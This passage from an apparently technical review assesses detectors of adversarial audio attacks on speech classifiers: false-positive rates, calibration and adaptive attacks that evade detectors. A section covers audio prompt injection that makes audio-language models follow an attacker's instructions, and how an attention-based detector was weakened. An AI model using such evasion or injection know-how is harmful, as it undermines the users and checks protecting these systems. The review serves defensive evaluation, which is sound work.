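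Neglecting base rates is a common mistake in security research. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) examined published papers for ten common pitfalls and found that each affected 17% to 90% of them. The study also surveyed the papers' authors, and 49 replied. They agreed in 77% of their answers that the base-rate fallacy occurs frequently in security papers, and in 46% that it is easy to avoid.

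### How precise are the figures?

A detection rate from a small test is only a rough estimate. If a detector catches a share p of n clips, the Wilson method gives a 95% confidence interval of

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The 95% confidence interval for 94 detections out of 100 runs from 87.5% to 97.2%, while for 940 out of 1,000 it runs from 92.4% to 95.3%. Calculating the interval for Xu and colleagues' results requires knowing how many clips they used.

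The formula assumes that the clips are independent, which they often aren't. A test may use several recordings of one speaker, or a single target sentence for every attack, as Jayashankar and colleagues did. The true uncertainty is then larger than the formula gives. Repeating the analysis doesn't necessarily fix this. Liu and Ditzler averaged their results over 50 random divisions into training and test clips, but all 50 came from the same 100 recordings. Averaging reduces the effect of how the clips were divided, but the result still depends on which recordings were chosen.

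Measuring a low false-positive rate accurately takes an especially large test set. If a detector flags 2 of 200 clean clips, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 3.6%, so the true rate could be more than three times the measured 1%. If it flags 100 of 10,000, the interval narrows to between 0.8% and 1.2%. If it flags none of n clips, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clips without a false alarm. Clean speech is easy to obtain, and Warden's dataset alone has more than 100,000 recordings.

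### Choices that can inflate a result

Developers can make a detector look better than it is by using the test clips to choose a layer or threshold. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) lists data snooping and biased parameter selection among the pitfalls researchers should study before designing an experiment.

Reporting only the best of several results inflates the score more when developers try more options or the test is noisier. Akinwande and colleagues reported the best of four DeepSpeech layers. With 200 clean and 90 adversarial clips, the AUC of a layer that couldn't detect attacks would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.04, and the best of four such layers, if independent, would average 0.54. Picking the best layer therefore can't explain an AUC of 0.98.

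Testing a detector on the attack used to develop it probably matters more. *DistriBlock* built one version of its detector from clean speech alone and trained another, a small neural network, on 80 examples of Carlini and Wagner's attack. It then tested both versions on other attacks, alongside two other detection methods, noise flooding and temporal dependency. The table gives each detector's AUC for distinguishing attacks from clean recordings, averaged over seven transcription models.

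| Attack | Set up on clean speech | Trained network | Noise flooding | Temporal dependency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Masked | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Kenansville | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Genetic | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

The masked attack resembles Carlini and Wagner's and was detected just as well. The last three attacks are untargeted. Kenansville, which removes some frequency components from the speech, was fairly easy to detect, but the genetic attack was hard for every method. The researchers wanted thresholds that would catch at least half of the attacks and, where possible, flag no more than 1% of clean clips. For the three untargeted attacks, the version set up on clean speech had an average false-positive rate of 49%.

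Depending on the model, between 4% and 23% of the genetic attack's clips left the transcript unchanged, and there is little reason for a detector to flag those. Most of the others changed only some of the words. On a command classifier, a successful attack always changes the whole output, so detection may be easier there. Consistent with this, Rajaratnam and Kalita's noise flooding caught 93.5% of genetic-attack clips on spoken commands. The large difference between the two tasks is another reason not to compare a detection rate on commands with one on sentences.

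The nature of the genetic attack may also make it hard to detect. *Adversarial Example Detection by Classification for Deep Speech Recognition* describes its perturbation as larger than that of Carlini and Wagner's attack but more like everyday noise. If so, a detector sensitive enough to catch it may also flag harmless recordings of a fan or a passing car.

### False alarms from unusual speech

An accent, background noise or a cheap microphone can make clean audio unusual, but none of the activation studies in the table appears to report how false alarms vary with these conditions. The best evidence on this comes from other detectors.

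*DistriBlock* made the noisy recordings mentioned above by adding background sounds and room echoes to clean test clips. This raised the word error rate of an English transformer model from 3% to 12%. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, the average AUC of the trained network fell from 0.99 to 0.95, and on Italian speech it fell from 0.996 to 0.910. The AUC of noise flooding rose from 0.90 to 0.95. So everyday noise moderately weakens some detectors. But AUC doesn't measure how many noisy clips would exceed a threshold that a defender chose using clean speech.

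Park, Ji and Kim (2021) counted such errors directly in *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples with Logit Noising*. Their detector adds random noise to the scores that DeepSpeech gives each character and checks how much the transcript changes. They tested it and several other detectors on 500 clips per attack. For Yakura and Sakuma's over-the-air attack, they played the adversarial and clean clips through a loudspeaker and recorded them on a phone.

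| Detector | Clean files flagged | Clean playback flagged | Carlini-Wagner missed | Over-the-air attack missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit noising | 0% | 0.6% | 0% | 1.4% |
| Added reverberation | 0% | 2.0% | 0% | 10.6% |
| Temporal dependency, half the clip | 1.2% | 5.4% | 14.2% | 58.8% |
| Filtering the input | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98.6% |

Filtering was perfect on files but nearly useless against the over-the-air attack, whose perturbations are designed to survive changes to the sound. Results for files, which are all that Xu and colleagues report, may therefore be very different from results for sound played in a room. Logit noising did well in both cases, but Park and colleagues chose its settings using examples of these two attacks, and they used only one small room, one loudspeaker and one phone.

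Clip length also affects the false-positive rate. Temporal dependency wrongly flagged 1.2% of clean files averaging 4.6 seconds and 23% of those averaging 2.2 seconds. This is another reason to doubt Xu and colleagues' comparison with that method, because their commands lasted only one second.

False alarms also seem to be more common on speech that the recogniser tends to get wrong. Rajaratnam and colleagues tested detectors that alter a command and classify it again. They found that the classifier was right on 92.7% of the clean clips that the detectors accepted but only 40.4% of those wrongly flagged. Given the classifier's overall accuracy of 90.3%, these figures imply that the detectors flagged about 28% of the clean clips it had misclassified and 2% of those it had classified correctly.

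This makes false alarms less harmful in one respect. Roughly 60% of them stopped the device from acting on the wrong word, so asking the user to repeat the command would have been useful anyway. But people whose accents are rare in the training data may already have more of their commands misheard, so they would probably get more false alarms too. Nobody has tested whether the activation check has this effect.

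*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives a more general reason to expect an overlap between attacks and ordinary mistakes. It argues that adversarial examples and errors on randomly corrupted images are two forms of the same weakness, and recommends testing defences on naturally degraded inputs as well as on attacks.

Some recent image detectors have passed such a test. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports 96.4% accuracy when the harmless images contain random noise. If the test used equal numbers of harmless and adversarial images, the detector's precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of about 3%. The benchmark also includes blur, fog, snow and compression, but the results table covers only noise.

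### Setting the threshold on clean speech

A defender can control the false-positive rate without any examples of attacks. Yun and colleagues use a simple rule for their image detector. Given n clean inputs that played no part in building the detector, and a desired false-positive rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

With 999 clean clips and α = 1%, k is 990, so the threshold is the tenth-highest score. A new clean clip is equally likely to take any of 1,000 places in the ranking, ten of which are above the threshold. The rule therefore gives a false-positive rate of 1%, averaged over different sets of calibration clips. A 1% limit requires at least 99 calibration clips.

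Yun and colleagues calibrated their detector on 5,000 images, with a target false-positive rate of 5%. It wrongly flagged 5.58% of another 5,000 images (95% interval 4.98% to 6.25%). The guarantee holds only if future inputs resemble the calibration set, and the detector flagged too many images after severe but harmless changes. Recalibrating on images with the same changes brought the rate back to between 4.5% and 5.4%. A detector for a home speaker would therefore need to be calibrated on recordings from the speaker's own microphone, ideally made in real homes.

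*USAD* (2026) includes a stricter test, which sets the threshold so that the detector flags at most 1%, 3% or 5% of unusual clean data and then measures how many attacks it still catches. The method works on batches of images, so it wouldn't suit single commands, but the same test would work for a detector that scores one clip at a time.

### What would be enough?

In a convincing test of the activation check, researchers would fix the layer, the standard patterns and the threshold before looking at the test clips. Their main result would be the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate, reported separately for each attack, including at least one they hadn't used to choose the settings. They should count only clips that fool the classifier as adversarial, and state how loud the perturbations in those clips are, since louder ones are generally easier to detect.

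Measuring the false-positive rate takes about 10,000 clean clips from speakers whose recordings were not used to build the standard patterns. Researchers should report the rate separately by accent, background noise, microphone, and whether the classifier recognised the word. They should also play clean and adversarial clips through the same loudspeaker. Security researchers seem to know that this step is often missing, since 92% of the answers in the survey by *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* agreed that lab-only evaluations are frequent.

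The test should also use the two controls mentioned earlier (the unaltered originals of the adversarial clips and copies with equally loud random noise) and include an attacker who knows about the detector.

Apart from the playback and the informed attacker, this would be a small project. At 146 milliseconds per clip, a Raspberry Pi could run Google's classifier on 10,000 clean recordings in about 25 minutes. The genetic attack took a median of 37 seconds per clip, so making 1,000 adversarial examples would take roughly ten hours on hardware similar to Alzantot and colleagues'.

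## Does detection survive an attacker who knows the detector?

Nearly all the detection rates so far come from attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knows about the detector can look for a quiet perturbation that makes the classifier output "no" and also keeps the suspicion score below the threshold. This can't be ruled out in advance, because the detector computes the score from a clip that the attacker controls. Researchers call an attack designed with knowledge of both the model and the detector an adaptive attack.

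Testing a detector against an attacker who knows how it works is decisive because an attacker, unlike background noise, can adapt to a defence. An attacker with a copy of the system can also test clips on it in private. If the detector catches 90% of clips and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 22 different clips has a 90% chance that at least one gets through, and only has to play that one.

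### Image detectors that read internal layers

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten image detectors against three kinds of attacker: one who didn't know about the detector, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew how it worked but not its exact parameters. The fully informed attacker evaded all ten. Five added no protection, three forced the attacker to use slightly larger perturbations, and two gave more protection than that, but only on simple images.

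Several of the ten detectors used a network's internal layers. In one, a second network attached to the convolutional layers caught 99% of simple attacks such as FGSM. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images, even though the attacker wasn't trying to evade it. An attacker who knew the detector evaded it completely with perturbations 34% larger but still invisible. Li and Li's detector also did badly before anyone tried to evade it. In their own tests, its first stage caught 80% of adversarial images without flagging any clean ones. On CIFAR-10, the same stage caught 56% of Carlini-Wagner images and wrongly flagged 40% of clean ones.

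The detector most similar to the audio correlation check compares an image's activations in the last hidden layer with those of clean images of the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, it failed even when the attacker hadn't adapted to it. On handwritten digits, it detected ordinary attacks, and evading it took perturbations almost twice as large (3.81 compared with 2.05), which people could begin to notice. The attacker didn't need the defender's reference images, because a separate set one-twentieth the size of the training data worked just as well.

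The detector that held up best used dropout, like the one that Jayashankar and colleagues later built for speech. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. They then redesigned the attack's objective and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the new attack needed perturbations about five times as large, though still too small to see. The detector would have looked fairly robust if they had stopped after the first attack. Jayashankar and colleagues' detector was 88.5% accurate against perturbations made to survive dropout, but that figure comes from a single kind of attack, and a better one might lower it.

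By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included some test against an attacker who knew the defence, compared with almost none in 2017. Yet in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used existing techniques to get past thirteen published defences, most of which had been tested this way. The original tests had often missed the weaknesses because their attacks optimised a quantity that didn't properly measure success.

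They also described a weakness that many detectors share. An attacker can try to match the internal features of a real example of the target class, not just get its label. If an altered "yes" produced the same activations as a real "no", a detector using that layer could not tell them apart. One defence, which used specially trained detectors, still partly worked, with accuracy on attacked images falling from 55% to 37% at a false-positive rate of 5%.

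### Evading temporal dependency

One of the thirteen defences was temporal dependency, the audio detector that compares a transcript of part of a clip with a transcript of the whole. Yang and colleagues had reported that the detector resisted their own adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that these attacks sometimes failed even with no limit on loudness. An unlimited attack should always succeed because it can drown out the original speech, so the failures suggested a fault in the attack.

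Their own attack produced the target sentence and evaded the detector every time, even when the detector chose at random where to cut the clip. The median perturbation, measured by its largest change to any sample, rose from 41 to 46 on a 16-bit scale, an increase of about 1 dB.

*Adversarial Audio Attacks that Evade Temporal Dependency* (Liu and Ditzler, 2020) describes an attack that made DeepSpeech's output depend less on the network's memory of the rest of the clip, so that cutting the clip changed the transcript less. On 100 Common Voice clips, the temporal dependency detector's AUC fell from 0.936 to 0.662 when it counted word errors and from 0.916 to 0.622 when it counted character errors. The average perturbation rose from −45 to −30 dB, and the transcripts matched the target slightly less well.

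Thus one study evaded the detector completely with 1 dB of extra loudness, while the other used 15 dB and evaded the same detector only partially. The extra loudness in any one study is therefore only an upper limit on what evasion requires. *Generating Robust Audio Adversarial Examples with Temporal Dependency* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) even reports reducing the audible noise while resisting defences of this kind.

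### Is subset scanning too expensive to evade?

Akinwande and colleagues didn't try to evade their own detector, which searches a layer for the group of units with the most unusually high activations. They accepted that an informed attacker might evade it by making a clip's p-values look evenly spread, but argued that this would take a lot of computation because the attack would have to work in every layer and for every group of units the search considers. Qin and colleagues' masked attack already took about ten hours per clip on a machine with two Tesla K80 graphics cards, and evasion would add to that time.

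However, the ten hours are how long an ordinary attack takes. Nobody measured how long it takes to evade the detector, and there are several reasons to think the argument overstates that time.

An attacker has to consider only the layers that the defender scans. In the published tests, just four of twelve combinations of layer and dataset had an AUC above 0.6, so a defender has few useful layers to scan. The large number of groups adds little difficulty, because the score depends only on the sorted p-values. An attacker who made those values resemble a clean clip's wouldn't have to handle each group separately. The scan also can't detect unusually low activations, so the attacker has some room to change the layer's activations without raising the score.

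A more serious obstacle for the attacker is that p-values are based on ranks, so they change in jumps, whereas gradient-based attacks need quantities that change smoothly. Attackers can often substitute a smooth approximation, but Tramèr and colleagues warn that this doesn't work for every function. Akinwande and colleagues also suggested varying one of the scan's settings at random, so that an attacker would have to prepare for every value. But random cutting did not protect the temporal dependency defence, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adding randomness rarely helps a defence that doesn't rely on it in a principled way.

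Even if evasion took many hours, an attacker could reasonably spend them on a clip that works repeatedly. The time needed per clip would mainly deter someone who needed a new perturbation for every recording.

### The correlation check

Xu and colleagues report no adaptive test in *DoPa* or *LanCe*. Their inconsistency score may be easier to attack than subset scanning because it uses a single layer and changes smoothly with the activations. An attacker could therefore use gradients to lower the score as well as to fool the classifier.

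Evading the detector may even help the attacker fool the classifier. In the earlier six-unit example, an altered "yes" produced the activations (7, 3, 4, 1, 3, 0) and an inconsistency score of 0.215, well above the threshold of 0.11. Suppose the attacker moves one unit of activity from the third position to the second, giving (7, 4, 3, 1, 3, 0). The score falls to 0.089, so the detector accepts the clip. The logit for "no" also rises from 10 to 11 and the logit for "yes" falls from 8 to 6, so the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong word. Both effects occur because the change brings the activations closer to the standard pattern for "no", which is the pattern that normally occurs when the classifier correctly outputs "no". If the device repairs only flagged clips, an attacker who evades the detector also avoids the repair.

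The example assumes that the attacker can adjust activations one at a time. In a real clip, any change to the sound alters many activations together, so producing the combination the attacker wants might require an audible perturbation. How loud the perturbation would have to be is still unknown, but an experiment could measure it.

Keeping the standard patterns secret would probably not help much. They are averages over clean speech, and anyone with a copy of the classifier can make similar ones from Warden's public recordings.

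Hussain and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks are harder on speech than on images because a targeted attack has to produce the right characters throughout the recording, whether or not the defence is applied. This may protect transcription systems, but it does not protect a command classifier, which makes only one decision per clip.

### Newer detectors against informed attackers

TRAIT compares a model's outputs with those of checkpoints saved during training. Gao and colleagues tested it against an attacker who had all the checkpoints and tried to make each altered input produce nearly the same curve of losses as its clean original. Under a strict similarity requirement, only 3.3% of attempts fooled the classifier, and TRAIT detected 95.2% of those with a false-positive rate of 2.4%. When the attacker had to train substitute checkpoints, detection exceeded 99%.

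These are the best results for any detector in this section, but the test was fairly weak. It used FGSM, an attack that Carlini and Wagner had advised researchers not to rely on alone. It also required each altered input to match its own original's curve, although TRAIT accepts any curve that looks like clean data. With a looser requirement, the attack succeeded 76% of the time, but Gao and colleagues don't report how many of those inputs TRAIT detected. The experiment used small colour photographs and a ResNet-18, so it doesn't show how well TRAIT would protect AudioNet, the small speech CNN in the same study, from an informed attacker.

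Internal signals have also had mixed success in much larger models. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked models that accept both sound and text and can use tools such as web search. The altered audio made a model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. Detectors based on the model's outputs did poorly. For example, a version of WaveGuard had an AUC below 0.6.

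A detector based on attention worked much better. Attention weights determine how much each part of the input contributes as the model writes its answer. The attack drew attention towards the altered audio and away from the user's request, and a linear classifier recognised this shift with a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.93. To evade the detector, Chen and colleagues then weakened the part of the attack that steers attention. Precision fell to 0.90 and recall to 0.69, so the detector missed 31% of attacks instead of 7%. The change lowered the attack's success rate by at most 10 percentage points.

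Precision fell, and if both tests had the same mix of clean and adversarial clips, these figures imply that the false-positive rate roughly quadrupled. Changing the attack can't make a fixed detector flag more clean clips, so Chen and colleagues probably retrained it on the new attack. A detector trained only on the original attack might have missed more of the new adversarial clips.

The attacks took 32 to 107 minutes on two L40 graphics cards, which are much newer than the K80s Akinwande and colleagues used. The models and attacks differ too much for a direct comparison, but these times show that attacking a large audio model can take less than ten hours. The detector has no direct counterpart in Google's command classifier, because that model has no attention weights and no separate user request to ignore.

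Mallat, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting SSL Representations for Spoof Detection*, studied the different task of telling real human speech from computer-generated or converted speech. They trained a linear classifier on each of the 13 sets of activations from the general-purpose speech model WavLM. The best layer had an equal error rate of 6.1% on the test set, meaning that at the threshold where the two error rates match, the classifier missed 6.1% of fake clips and wrongly flagged 6.1% of real ones. But for fake speech that had gone through adversarial filters, designed either to fool detectors or to imitate a particular speaker's voice, the equal error rate stayed above 20% at every layer.

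Mallat and colleagues conclude that detectors that look for artefacts have a fundamental limitation, but they tested only ready-made attacks from a public database against simple linear classifiers trained on unfiltered speech. In the later layers, the classifiers also had error rates above 30% on three kinds of unfiltered synthetic speech, so filtering wasn't the only cause of the errors. However, nobody had tuned the filters against these classifiers, and an attacker who did might do better still.

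The study mainly gives less reason to expect that another layer of the command classifier will reveal what the chosen layer misses. Google's network has only two convolutional layers to choose from. Unlike fake speech, an altered command usually starts as a real recording, so the perturbation is the only artificial part to find.

### What evasion costs the attacker

Defenders can reply that a beatable detector can still be useful if it forces an attacker to make the perturbation louder, accept more failures or give up on playing the clip through a loudspeaker. Hussain and colleagues measured the first of these effects by attacking WaveGuard, which alters a clip and checks whether the transcript changes. The table compares their results with those for temporal dependency, giving the perturbation's size as a multiple of the size needed without a detector.

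| Detector | Attack by | Perturbation | AUC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal dependency | Tramèr and colleagues | 1.1 times | not given (all clips evaded it) |
| Temporal dependency | Liu and Ditzler | about 5.6 times | 0.62–0.66 |
| WaveGuard, filtering | Hussain and colleagues | 1.1 times | 0.45 |
| WaveGuard, rounding | Hussain and colleagues | 2.7 times | 0.11 |
| WaveGuard, resampling | Hussain and colleagues | 4.2 times | 0.31 |
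| WaveGuard, linear predictive coding | Hussain and colleagues | 27 times | 0.21 |
| WaveGuard, mel spectrogram | Hussain and colleagues | 30 times | 0.48 |

The last two versions rebuild the sound from a compact description of speech, so a perturbation survives only if it changes that description. Evading them took perturbations of about −17 and −15 dB, which are clearly audible. At −29 dB, the mel version still had an AUC of 0.97. These results come from the defence's designers, and a better attack might need smaller perturbations, as happened with temporal dependency. Still, the 30-fold increase could be a large overestimate and remain well above the 1.1-fold one.

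The correlation check has no comparable step that discards information. It reads the same activations that the classifier uses, so there is less reason to expect that evading it would require a large increase in loudness. Combining it with a detector that rebuilds the sound might help, because the attacker would have to evade both, but Carlini and Wagner's results give reason not to assume that a second check makes evasion hard.

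Playback could also make an attack harder. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) reports that one attack on an audio-language model still worked 70% of the time after noise reduction when the altered file went directly to the model. When an iPhone recorded the audio first, noise reduction stopped the attack every time. The paper adds that attackers who know about such processing could design audio to survive it. An attacker targeting a home speaker would have to do that while also fooling the classifier, evading the detector and keeping the sound inconspicuous. Nobody appears to have measured how often an attack on a command classifier can do all four.

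A detector is also more useful when attackers can't get a copy to practise on. They then have to try clips on the real device, where each flagged attempt can alert the owner or trigger a temporary lock. This advantage largely disappears when both the classifier and the detector are published.
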